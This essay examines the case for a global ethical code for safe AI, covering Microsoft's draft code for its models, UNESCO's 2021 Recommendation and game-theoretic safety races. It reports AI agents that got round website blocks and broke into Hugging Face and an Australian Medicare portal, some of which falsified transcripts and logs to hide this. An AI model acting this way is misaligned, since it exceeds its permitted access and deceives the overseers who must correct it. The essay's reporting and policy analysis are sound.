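# A global ethical code for safe AI: the argument for one and the codes drafted so far

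## What an ethical code for AI is and what global recognition means

An ethical code for artificial intelligence (AI) is a written set of values and rules of conduct that its drafters ask a named group to follow, such as governments, the members of a profession or the staff of a company. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has written one, and so have professional associations, AI companies and groups of governments. Some people argue that a single code that everybody recognises would make the world safer. Both "code" and "recognises" need defining before anyone can judge that proposal, because "code" covers several different kinds of document and "recognises" can mean anything from a vote at a conference to inspections for compliance.

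### One rule in five forms

Most people who write about AI would accept some version of the demand that a human must be able to override the system. Drafters can write this demand in at least five forms, and the table gives an invented example of each.

| Form | The override rule in that form | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | "AI should remain under human control." | Mostly argument about whether there was a breach |
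| Rule in an ethical code | "Members shall not release a system that its users cannot stop." | Whatever the body behind the code can do, from expulsion to nothing |
| Soft law | "States should ensure that officials can override the AI systems they use." | Awkward questions from other governments |
| Technical standard | "A stop command shall halt the system, and every process it has started, within two seconds in 1,000 consecutive trials." | The product fails the test |
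| Binding law | "No company shall supply a system without a working stop control." | A fine, a lawsuit or a ban |

A principle is a general statement of what people should respect, such as fairness or human control. It does not by itself settle what to do in a given case, such as whether a passenger should be able to override a self-driving car's emergency braking. An ethical code normally starts from principles and adds rules of conduct for the group it covers. Soft law means written norms that states or firms endorse without taking on a legal duty to obey them. UNESCO's text is a type of soft law called a Recommendation, which the agency's member states adopt and are asked to act on. A technical standard comes from a standards body and sets out a process or requirement precisely enough for someone to check compliance. Binding law means statutes and treaties whose breach has legal consequences.

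Precision and binding force vary separately, so the table should not be read as a ranking from weak to strong. A technical standard can specify timing to the millisecond and still be voluntary, while a statute can require "appropriate" oversight and leave the courts to decide what that means. The forms also overlap, since an ethical code that governments endorse is also soft law. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, a set of rules for businesses that use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, combined the loose wording of a principle with binding force. It required customers to "implement meaningful human oversight", as appropriate for the circumstances, as a condition of using the service.

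According to an introductory University of Oxford page on ethics in AI, many codes of conduct, such as the rules of a private club, are not ethical codes. People can also recognise a code as ethical without approving of it, as a pacifist who rejects all war can with a military code of ethics. A code seems to count as ethical when its rules deal with matters people consider serious. On this view, some documents that govern the making of AI might be safety standards or technical specifications with ethical consequences, rather than ethical codes. Any global code also faces a difficulty of scope, according to the same page, because a professional code usually covers only the service the profession provides, whereas the uses of AI together extend to nearly all of life.

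### Whom a code addresses

The override rule requires different things of different groups. UNESCO's Recommendation, which 193 states adopted, is addressed to governments, which can act on the rule by passing a law or by refusing to buy systems their officials cannot stop. Organisations that use AI without building it, such as banks and hospitals, often get their rules from a supplier. For example, Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* sets out requirements that all customers of its AI services "must adhere to in good faith".

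Other codes address individuals. The AAAI, an association of AI researchers, adapted its code of professional ethics from that of the ACM, an association of computing professionals, and wrote it for practitioners, instructors and students. For one of them, following the override rule might mean refusing to sign off on a product.

Companies that develop AI are another group, and the European Union has a code of practice that they can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, its binding law on AI. The code's heaviest obligations concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The safety and security chapter was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under those obligations, according to its drafters' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

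A code for governments needs nearly two hundred signatures to be called universal, and a code for professionals needs the agreement of a very large, scattered workforce. A code for frontier AI developers might cover most of the relevant conduct with about a dozen signatories, if they were the right ones.

Finally, a code can be addressed to the AI model itself. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a "constitution" for its model, Claude, and uses the document in training. Anthropic wrote it "with Claude as its primary audience". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, quotes that phrase with some alarm in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (Suleyman, 2026). He had released a rulebook for his own models two days before that essay appeared.

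### Microsoft's draft code for its models

Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026 and opened it to six weeks of public comment. The draft covers the behaviour of the MAI models, the family that Microsoft builds in-house. Revell reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) that the draft is 37 pages long. It took five to six months to prepare, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. Microsoft consulted specialists in law, ethics, philosophy and other fields, and focus groups of ordinary people.

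The core of the code is a chain of command in which the code comes first, then the policies of "operators" (the businesses that build products on the models), then the wishes of users. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists the red lines that hold whatever an operator or user wants: no help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, no malicious deepfakes, no deception to escape human oversight, and no resistance when authorised people correct the model or shut it down. If a model hands part of its work to other AI systems, those systems must keep within limits at least as strict and obey shutdown instructions.

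The closest reading is Hennis (2026), *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, an article for a consultancy that advises businesses on AI rules. Several of the clauses it highlights are specific enough to test. A model working on its own must have an agreed stopping condition, and once it reaches that point it may not continue or restart without new authorisation. It may not hide the record of its actions from human auditors. Text in a file or on a web page has no authority over it by default, which guards against attackers who plant instructions for an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). If a model can finish a job only by meaningfully violating the code, it must fail at the job.

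These clauses respond to recent events. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposedly sealed off for a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By Suleyman's account, they also falsified transcripts of their commands and edited their logs to hide what they had done.

Microsoft's draft has some features of a code of ethics. It contains values, and Microsoft gives its single overriding objective as "that humans must retain meaningful control over AI" (quoted in Tilo, 2026, *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*). It also has implications for people's conduct. Microsoft calls the draft the main document behind its training methods, technical controls, monitoring and "organisational culture", so its engineers would presumably have to follow it. Operators take on responsibility for using the models appropriately.

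Microsoft's draft applies to particular models, whereas a professional code would apply to an engineer whatever product they worked on. As Hennis points out, the draft's glossary limits it to MAI models and excludes others that Microsoft merely uses or hosts. The draft therefore wouldn't prevent a Microsoft engineer from deploying another company's model that resists being shut down. Some of its rules also make no sense for humans. A ban on helping with cyberattacks could go into the AAAI's code unchanged, but a rule about accepting being switched off could not, because no person has that professional duty.

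Suleyman describes AI systems as "internally hollow", without motives or preferences, which also makes the draft harder to class as ethics for the models. If he is right, there is no one in the model who could be asked to follow a code, and the draft is best understood as a specification for engineers. Two leading developers have therefore written rulebooks for their models that contradict each other on a basic question of value. Anthropic treats its model's moral status as an open question and addresses Claude directly, while Microsoft rejects outright "the idea that models might deserve welfare".

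The draft therefore fits the definition of an ethical code only if a family of models can count as a "named group". It seems more useful to call it a behavioural specification with ethical content and to distinguish it from codes for people. A code for companies could still govern how developers write and use such specifications. It might oblige every developer to publish one and let outsiders test models against it. Suleyman asks for something in this direction when he calls for "collective norms around how training documentation is drafted and deployed".

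### Two senses of "safe AI"

People who agree that a code should make AI safe may mean different things by "safe". In the narrow sense, a system is safe if it works properly, so a medical system that misreads scans from a new type of scanner is unsafe. Microsoft's general principles for AI, which predate the draft code, use roughly this sense. ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Responsible AI Principles* reproduces their wording, under which systems should work as their designers intended, cope with situations nobody anticipated and resist harmful manipulation.

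The wide sense covers what AI might do to society even when nothing malfunctions. In a September 2026 essay that Tilo quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the risks as losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and "serious economic disruption". A model that writes effective attack code for a criminal may be working as its designers intended, but it would still be dangerous by Amodei's list. Conversely, an MAI model that abandons a job to stay within Microsoft's code will look unreliable to the customer who wanted it done, although Microsoft would say that the model behaved safely.

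A middle definition of safety works best for comparing codes. Under this definition, AI is safe if it does not cause serious unintended harm, from everyday failures up to loss of human control. This excludes most of the economic disruption on Amodei's list, which is at least as much a matter for tax and labour policy as for a code of conduct. Drafters often use the word more narrowly or more broadly, so two codes with commitments to "safety" may have little in common.

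### Three degrees of recognition

The weakest way to recognise a code is to endorse it, as when a government votes for the text or a company signs it. A stronger way is to write its requirements into one's own rules, such as a ministry's purchasing terms or a company's engineering manual. The strongest is to have someone check whether conduct matches the text, though the value of the check depends a good deal on whether the checker is independent of those it checks.

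Microsoft's arrangements show how much these degrees of recognition can differ within one company. It endorses a set of public principles and has written them into an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, which tells engineering teams how to apply them. A committee of its board is responsible for oversight. This is recognition of the second degree, but independent checking is weaker. In its submission to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international scheme under which companies describe their own safety practices, Microsoft says it relies on its own "red team", staff who attack a system to find its weak points, for its highest-risk models. The submission also mentions external research, but it is still the company's own account. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, judges that no customer or regulator can directly enforce the principles, though American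 law on deceptive business practices might apply in some cases.

Hennis notes that in September 2026 Microsoft was not yet using its draft code for MAI models to train anything. The company planned a revised version for the end of the year, to guide development from 2027, and described the text as a "north star" rather than a guarantee of how its models perform today.

UNESCO's Recommendation is the extreme case, since 193 states have endorsed it and no inspector can penalise any of them for ignoring it. Such texts probably win wide support partly because their wording is vague. Governments with very different politics can all agree that AI should remain under human control, because none of them has to say what would count as losing control. An auditor would need a rule closer to Microsoft's stopping condition, which they could check by looking in the logs to see whether the model stopped.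 A more exact rule is easier to check, but it also gives governments and companies more reasons not to sign.

An ethical code for AI needs a way to check that people follow it. The University of Oxford page recounts Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce a queen and murder a king. Plato used the story to ask why anyone should behave well when nobody can see them. The question is practical for AI because outsiders usually cannot tell how a system reaches its results or what a company does with it in private. A code that relies on respect for its authors therefore relies on people to behave well unobserved.

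Some company leaders accept this, at least in public. Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that coordination between AI companies "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". He said the obstacles were finding a neutral third party, defining what an evaluator inside a company would do, setting a start date and settling the details with regulators. Amodei had just promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents.

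## The argument for a single global code, premise by premise

The argument for one global code has five premises:

1. Care falls short when each country or firm decides for itself how much to take.
2. The codes that already exist do not supply a common rule.
3. The people who would have to accept a code can agree on a text specific enough to use.
4. A code changes conduct.
5. One code works better than the alternatives, such as several codes or binding law.

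The argument needs all five premises, but some would weaken it more than others if they were false. If premise 1 is false, there is no problem for a global code to solve. If premise 3 is false, there is no usable text to recognise. If only premise 5 is false, codes could still do a lot of good, and the mistake would be insisting on a single one.

### Who has argued for one code

In April 2018 a select committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, proposed an AI code for every sector to adopt "nationally, and internationally". UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) lists the code's five principles. AI should serve the common good. It should be intelligible and fair. Nobody should use it to diminish people's data rights or privacy. All citizens should have a right to the education they need to flourish alongside AI. And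 nobody should give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

The committee wanted a code that organisations developing AI could sign up to, according to Computer Weekly's *Ethics key to AI development, says Lords committee*. The law firm Cooley (2018) reported that the committee thought blanket AI regulation inappropriate at that stage because each sector's regulators were better placed to judge. In its own summary, *AI in the UK*, the committee argued that a shared framework would give clarity, which is roughly premise 2. It also asked the government to convene a global summit to establish international norms, which assumes premise 3. Its chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, said that adopting the principles would help to mitigate the risks of AI, which is premise 4. People who propose a Hippocratic oath for AI developers also rely on that premise.

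The five principles are far from a code that anyone could follow. A developer cannot comply with the one about education, which is a job for schools and ministries. The government added little detail. One speaker in a Lords debate that November complained that ministers had merely noted some "high level themes" and missed the point of the recommendation (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018). By December 2020, another Lords committee wanted the government to move on from deciding what the ethics are, according to Wiggin's *Government publishes response to House of Lords Liaison Committee Report*.

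The philosopher Metzinger makes the most direct case for premise 1 in *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, an idea he first presented at the European Parliament in 2017. He argues that safety standards for AI research can work only if every country that takes part or invests in the research makes a binding commitment to them. Otherwise the work will move to countries with low standards and little political transparency, much as corporations move profits to avoid tax. He wants the European Union to write its own charter immediately while starting a political process towards a global one.

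A binding charter is closer to a treaty than to an ethical code, but Metzinger also recommends that any charter come with a code to guide researchers in their daily work. He doesn't expect to get the charter, because he thinks non-democratic governments, financiers and industry lobbyists will almost certainly block any serious global approach. He lists the global charter among the seven least realistic of his 15 recommendations. The charter he has in mind would include a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that knowingly risks creating conscious machines, which wouldn't make agreement any easier. So his views strongly support premise 1 but count fairly strongly against premise 3.

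Esposito, Tse and Jean, in *Why we need a global response to AI ethics*, come closest to defending premise 5. They imagine an unavoidable collision in the United States between a Chinese-made self-driving car and an American one with different ethical settings. They conclude that firms have no right to design rival ethical frameworks and that an international body should set the standards, although they doubt that a consensus on the moral questions will emerge. But both cars are on an American road, so American regulators could require the same settings in both. The example therefore supports only one rule per road network, and China and the United States don't share a network.

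Most of the prominent calls in 2026 have been for something other than a single code. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, has asked for global standards, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has asked for a global framework. In September, Albanese told the UN General Assembly that its mission "cannot be entrusted solely to the great powers" (Global Issues, *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law*, 2026).

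### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website that publishes spending and other statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Prime Minister Albanese described the breach in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) on 24 September. OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. When websites blocked its requests, it looked for ways around the blocks. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

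Documents tabled in the Australian parliament fill in the details, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline:

- **19 June.** Between about four and five in the morning, Australian time, the agent tries and fails to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turns to the Medicare portal and finds a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It reads parts of internal program files and settings, obtains a list of files, and creates a small test file on the server.
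- **12 August.** By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **10 September.** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September.** Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
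- **15 September.** The agency confirms that the vulnerability is real. The prime minister's office hears about it a few days later, nine days after the email.

OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything, so the direct harm was small.

The delay is more troubling. Eighty-three days passed between the breach and the email. OpenAI's security team knew about the breach for at least the last 29 days, and a duty to report promptly would have removed most of those 29 days. It would not have shortened the earlier period of up to 54 days, when the company apparently hadn't noticed what its agent had done. A code would need a second rule to shorten that period, requiring developers to monitor their agents closely enough to catch a break-in when it happens. Smalley and Greig (2026) reported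 in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI has since accepted that it should have told the government sooner.

The important fact for premise 1 is that only OpenAI was in a position to take care over how its unreleased model was tested. Australia had not bought the model, could not have inspected it and presumably did not know that it existed. The government found out only because the company sent an email. Australian officials could have protected their own server better, but they had no influence over the decision to give internet access to a model without the usual safeguards.

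The Lords code would not have helped much, because it is hard to show that OpenAI broke any of its five principles. The agent took no personal data, so the privacy principle doesn't clearly apply, and it hurt nobody. A lawyer might argue that getting around a block is a kind of deception, or that breaking into a health portal is contrary to the common good, but the code has no rule about unauthorised access or about admitting to it.

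### Why competition could make carelessness persist

One bad incident doesn't establish premise 1, because companies that have been embarrassed, as OpenAI was, often improve without any code. Supporters of a common rule need a reason to expect firms to keep taking too little care, and they usually point to competition. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, worked out this argument in detail in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

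The argument starts from the ordinary reasons companies have for making safe products. Customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages, and regulators impose fines. Each of these pressures is probably weaker for AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and its developers may not be able to either. The harm often falls on people who never bought the product. A court might buy a tool that predicts which defendants will reoffend, for example, but the defendants suffer if its predictions are biased. Services Australia similarly used a system whose errors harmed other people. Regulators need to understand the technology in detail, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can generally move to another.

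Competition can then make things worse. If finishing first is worth more than finishing second, a lab has a reason to spend less on safety so that it can move faster. Its rivals cut their own safety budgets to keep up. The labs all end up in about the same positions as before but with more dangerous systems, and each would have preferred that everyone had stayed careful.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made safety failures expensive in established industries. If that is right, racing to the bottom results from particular incentives, which people can change. How much a code could change those incentives depends on what they are.

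### Two games between two labs

In this example, two labs each choose between care and haste without knowing what the other will do. In the terms of Askell and colleagues, a careful lab keeps its safety investment at an acceptable level but still competes on everything else. The table gives invented payoffs for one lab in two games. The other lab faces the same payoffs.

| This lab's choice | Game A, rival careful | Game A, rival hasty | Game B, rival careful | Game B, rival hasty |
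|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Hasty | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Game A is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival is careful, a lab gets 4 by being hasty and 3 by being careful. If its rival is hasty, the lab gets 1 by being hasty and 0 by being careful. Haste is better by 1 whatever the lab believes its rival will do. Both labs therefore choose haste and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had been careful.

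Signing a code will fix this only if the expected penalty for rushing is more than 1 for each lab. The penalty could be a fine, lost contracts or the resignation of good engineers, so it doesn't have to come from a court. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty for each breach caught has to be more than 2, and if they catch one in ten, it has to be more than 10.

Game B is a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Here a lab that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too, with 4 instead of 3. A lab that expects haste does better with haste. Let *p* be the probability the lab gives to its rival being careful. The expected payoffs are then:

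- care: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- haste: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

Care is better when 4*p* is greater than 2*p* + 1, which happens when *p* is above one half. At 40% confidence in the rival, care is worth 1.6 and haste 1.8. At 60%, care is worth 2.4 and haste 2.2. So a public code that both labs trust could change what they do, without any fines, if it raises each lab's confidence from 40% to 60%. In Game A, care is worth 3*p* and haste 3*p* + 1, so haste is always worth 1 more, however much the labs trust each other.

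Askell and colleagues point out that when one company visibly loses trust in another, the other has reason to trust it less in return. In Game B, a single exposed breach could push both labs' trust in each other back below one half.

### Which game real labs are in

The two games differ in whether a lab would still prefer to cut corners if it were sure its rivals were being careful. Askell and colleagues left open whether AI labs face such a problem and how bad it would be.

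Several considerations they raise point towards Game A. When the leaders are close together, a small saving of time can change who is ahead. A very large prize for finishing first also points towards Game A. Fast progress might also mean that labs play the decisive round only once, with little chance to punish a cheat afterwards.

Other considerations point towards Game B. Labs that deal with each other over many years can retaliate against cheats and reward cooperation, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt. Finishing first may not be worth much, because followers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. A lab that causes a disaster may also bring burdensome regulation on the whole industry. The people who run and staff the labs also care about more than profit.

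What company leaders say in public doesn't settle the question. In both games, a lab is better off when its rival is careful, whatever it does itself. Suleyman's appeal for "collective norms" would therefore fit a lab in Game B looking for a partner, but also a lab in Game A that intended to cut corners. Better evidence would be a lab accepting a real setback, such as a delayed release, when it had good reason to think its rivals were doing the same.

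The answer probably differs from rule to rule, and labs could be in Game B for some rules and Game A for others. Reporting an incident like the Medicare breach takes some staff time and slows research very little. The main harm is to reputation, and it is worst for a company that reports while its rivals keep quiet. If everybody reports, nobody stands out, so a trusted code might well be enough. But if a rule required labs to hold back a finished model for six months of extra tests, a lab that skipped the tests while its rivals waited could gain a lot of customers, so that rule would need a penalty.

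Two labs are also easier to coordinate than a dozen. Suppose that a lab has ten rivals, that each is 90% likely to be careful independently of the rest, and that a single hasty rival spoils the benefits of care for everyone. The chance that all ten are careful is only about 35%, so haste is the better choice even with the payoffs of Game B. Care becomes the better choice only if each rival is more than about 93% likely to be careful. These assumptions are pessimistic, since one hasty lab may not spoil everything, but they suggest that a frontier code based on trust alone would need to cover nearly every frontier lab.

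In both games, companies choose to rush. Askell and colleagues admit that real companies may fail to foresee the results of spending too little on safety, and so break an agreement without meaning to. The Medicare case looks more like this, since nothing in the public account suggests that OpenAI weighed the risk to foreign servers and decided to accept it. A code could help prevent such failures in a more modest way, by listing precautions that busy engineers might not think of.

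Competition gives firms a reason to want a common rule, but not necessarily a global one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are all American, and American law could discourage all three from rushing. The case for a global rule depends on there being rivals abroad, or on Metzinger's prediction that research will move to wherever the rules are weakest. Askell and colleagues share that worry, but they also cite work by Genschel and Plümper suggesting that regulatory competition and international cooperation can sometimes raise standards, so governments won't necessarily race to the bottom.

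### Local harms and the reach of national law

Critics of premise 1 can say that most of the harm AI does is local. When a bank's system turns down good borrowers because of biased data, the bank, the borrowers and the regulator are usually in the same country. Even the Medicare breach had a local remedy, since Australia can close the gaps in its own defences without other countries' agreement. The portal had a flaw that a human hacker might have found, and the government's inbox for security warnings went unread for a day and a half. Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that the incident had exposed a series of gaps in the country's cyber defences.

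This objection is right about a large class of harms, and counts against any global code that tries to cover everything. It is weaker against a short code about what crosses borders. Fixing one portal protects only that portal, and the agent had already tried another Australian agency that morning. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledged unauthorised access to Australian government "websites", in the plural. Days after Albanese's announcement, news emerged that AI agents had got into American government sites as well. He said this reinforced the need for global standards, according to The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026). Every government could harden every server, but it would be much cheaper for the few companies that train such agents to contain them.

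The other main objection is that national law already reaches foreign firms. Australia's response is good evidence for it. Albanese set up a taskforce, sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, and referred the matter to a parliamentary committee on AI. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that criminal charges against the company were one possibility being examined. OpenAI apologised within a week, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before the committee in Sydney on 6 October. The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and the breach has strengthened its case for it. Albanese first said the breach showed why Australia needed standards, and two days later said it showed why the world needed them.

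Supporters of a global code can reasonably reply that all of this came after the breach, and after OpenAI had chosen to disclose it. A law can punish a company for staying silent only if somebody eventually finds out. Criminal law may also fit the case badly, since hacking offences usually depend on what a person intended, and nobody seems to have told the agent to break in. Australia also had leverage as a rich country of 27 million people, and its own signals intelligence agency helped with the investigation. A poorer country with a smaller market might have received the same email and had no way to check its claims.

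The reply supports a narrow version of premise 1. When AI agents act across borders, care by the country at risk is not enough, because the important decisions happen elsewhere and out of sight. But the reply shows a need for duties that bind developers wherever they are, and a treaty, or matching laws in the handful of countries where the developers are based, could supply those at least as well as an ethical code. National pressure did have limits in this case, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stayed away from the Sydney hearing and so, as Pearlman (2026) put it in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, avoided the full glare of publicity. But a voluntary code would not have made him attend either.

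## How UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation was drafted and what states fought over

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which governments negotiated in 2021, is the broadest test so far of premise 3, that agreement on a usable text is possible. Several drafts are public, and so is a report on the negotiations that names many of the states that objected. Together they show which words changed, roughly when, and in some cases who wanted the change.

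### Two years of drafting

In November 2019 UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, gave the agency two years to prepare a Recommendation. In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions, who worked online because the pandemic had just begun. They completed a text in about six weeks, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May.

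UNESCO then consulted the public. It received more than 800 online responses, over 500 people attended regional meetings, and partner organisations held workshops for about 500 more. This produced more than 50,000 comments, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the experts' revised text of 7 September. The experts had begun revising only in August, so each had about 2,000 comments to deal with in a few weeks, and UNESCO's staff presumably did much of the sorting.

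Forty-eight member states, a quarter of the total, then sent written comments, which UNESCO's staff worked into the text in January and February 2021. A committee of technical and legal experts chosen by governments met online in late April to settle the wording. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that five days of talks covered only the first 25 or so of 141 paragraphs, and that delegates left several of those in square brackets, the usual mark for wording not yet agreed.

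The chairman, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, had already persuaded delegates to discuss only substantive amendments that were important to their countries. To finish in time, the states added three weeks of consultations. They spent more than 40 hours over 12 days on over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. This averaged roughly eight minutes per amendment, though some paragraphs took many hours and delegates withdrew other amendments that nobody supported. The consultations could not make decisions, so the full committee went through the results in June and approved most of the paragraphs one by one.

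The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. According to *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022), a briefing by Japan's communications ministry, Russia, China and others proposed further technical amendments at the conference, but many states welcomed the text and its substance did not change.

### The drafts side by side

| Subject | Experts' first version, May 2020 | Experts' revision, September 2020 | Final text, 2021 |
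|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Research on "long-term AI" to "avoid catastrophic harms" | Research on "potential safety and security risks" | Research on potential safety and security risks |
| Values | Six | Four | Four, one of them renamed |
| Code and datasets | Transparency "does not usually include" sharing them | Transparency "may also require" sharing them in serious cases | As in September, slightly reworded |
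| Legal norms | Ethical standards help in "harmonizing" them | Ethical standards help in "harmonizing" them | Ethical standards help in "developing" norms |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | No such rule | No such rule | AI "should not be used" for either |

The first three changes date from the summer of 2020, when the independent experts still had the text, and the last two came after governments had received it.

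### What the experts changed in the summer of 2020

For anyone worried about loss of human control, the most important change is to the passage on catastrophe. In paragraph 40 of the May version, the experts asked for continuous support for research on the risks of different routes to "long-term AI", in order to "avoid catastrophic harms". They didn't define "long-term AI", but the phrase suggests systems far more capable than those of 2020.

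The experts dropped both phrases in their own revision, after the public consultation. The phrases were gone by 7 September, so governments cannot have removed them through written comments, which were due by the end of December, or in the negotiations, which began the following April. Some governments helped to host the regional meetings and may have commented there, but UNESCO's drafts include no explanation for the change.

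The experts strengthened some other provisions in the same revision. In May they had suggested that states consider international standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency". In September they wrote that states should develop such standards, and they added safety to the list of things to measure. They also asked states to "develop and implement" an international legal framework, which in May they had only asked states to consider.

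Paragraph 64 of the adopted text, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), still refers only to potential safety and security risks. This wording doesn't exclude catastrophes, but a government could comply by funding only research on misread hospital scans and hacked cameras.

The cut from six values to four was mostly tidying. The May version listed human dignity, human rights, leaving no one behind, living in harmony, trustworthiness, and protection of the environment. By September the experts had merged dignity with human rights and replaced "leaving no one behind" with diversity and inclusiveness, previously a principle. They no longer listed trustworthiness as a value, but described it as a result of following the principles.

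The change on code and datasets reversed the emphasis more than the rule. Under the May wording, transparency didn't usually require a company to hand over its code. Under the September wording, it may do so when human rights are under serious threat. The two positions are compatible, but the September sentence is easier to quote in support of a demand for code than a refusal. In the 2021 negotiations, Singapore objected that the sentence didn't make clear who should receive the code, and it feared for privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. The other states kept the sentence.

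### What changed once governments had the text

In both of the experts' drafts, globally accepted ethical standards could help in "harmonizing AI-related legal norms across the globe". In UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the version dated 25 June, they can help in "developing AI-related norms". Russia thought even "developing" was premature. Some governments had objected to the earlier wording because nobody had an international mandate to harmonise AI law. They added that a variety of norms might be useful because it leaves room for improvement, which is a good argument against premise 5, that one code works better than several.

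Other changes removed legal-sounding language. In the September draft, people had "the right to be aware" that an algorithm was behind a decision, but in the final text they "should be fully informed". Some states wanted to recognise only the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, and the committee agreed to keep the word "right" for privacy but not for information about algorithms. Britain and Singapore would have preferred the Declaration's narrower wording on privacy, which protects people from "arbitrary interference". The September draft also gave the most technologically advanced countries an "obligation of solidarity" with the least advanced, which became a "responsibility of solidarity" by June.

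The wording on discrimination also changed. The September draft said that a person's dignity does not depend on sexual orientation or gender identity, among other things. The final text's list, which runs from race and colour to disability, omits both but ends with "any other grounds". UNESCO's rapporteur recorded that delegates couldn't agree on the list in April and later adopted one from a working group, but did not say which governments wanted which words.

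At least one change strengthened the text, though others weakened it. In September the experts had called for humans to make the final decision in matters of life and death. The final text extends this to decisions whose effects are irreversible or hard to reverse.

The best-known addition is the sentence on social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and mass surveillance. It entered the text between September 2020 and June 2021. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* called it a ban, which is too strong for a Recommendation. Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's spokeswoman on the guidelines, told the newspaper that such technologies infringe human rights but did not name any country that used them. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for this kind of surveillance.

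Surprisingly, the rapporteur's report mentions no fight over the sentence. One likely reason is that the sentence doesn't define "mass surveillance", so a government with widespread street cameras can describe them as crime prevention and still vote for the text.

### Who objected, and what they got

The report names Iran in ten paragraphs, Russia in nine, Britain and Singapore in two each, and China in none. These counts warrant some caution because the report often refers only to "some Member States" and tends to name governments that asked for their views to go on record.

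Russia's main success was adding "on a voluntary basis" to the sentence in which UNESCO recommends that states apply the text. Several delegations thought this was obvious but accepted the addition. Russia had less success over UNESCO's planned tools for assessing each country's readiness for AI and the effects particular systems would have. It wanted UNESCO to provide them only on request, arguing that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Other states replied that they had already limited the readiness assessment to "interested Member States", which gives a reluctant government much the same protection.

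Iran wanted the text to criticise "unilateral coercive measures", the diplomatic term for sanctions that countries impose without UN authority. It argued that sanctions hold back AI in the countries they affect. Most delegations considered this a matter of international law and security outside UNESCO's mandate. As a compromise, they added the words "including through multilateralism" to a passage on global cooperation, without mentioning sanctions. Iran did obtain references to the UN Charter and, with others, to the Declaration on the Right to Development. It also tried to single out companies whose activities affect other countries. The committee rejected that amendment but added AI systems with "extra-territorial impact" to the paragraph on transparency. The phrase would cover an American company's agent that breaks into an Australian portal.

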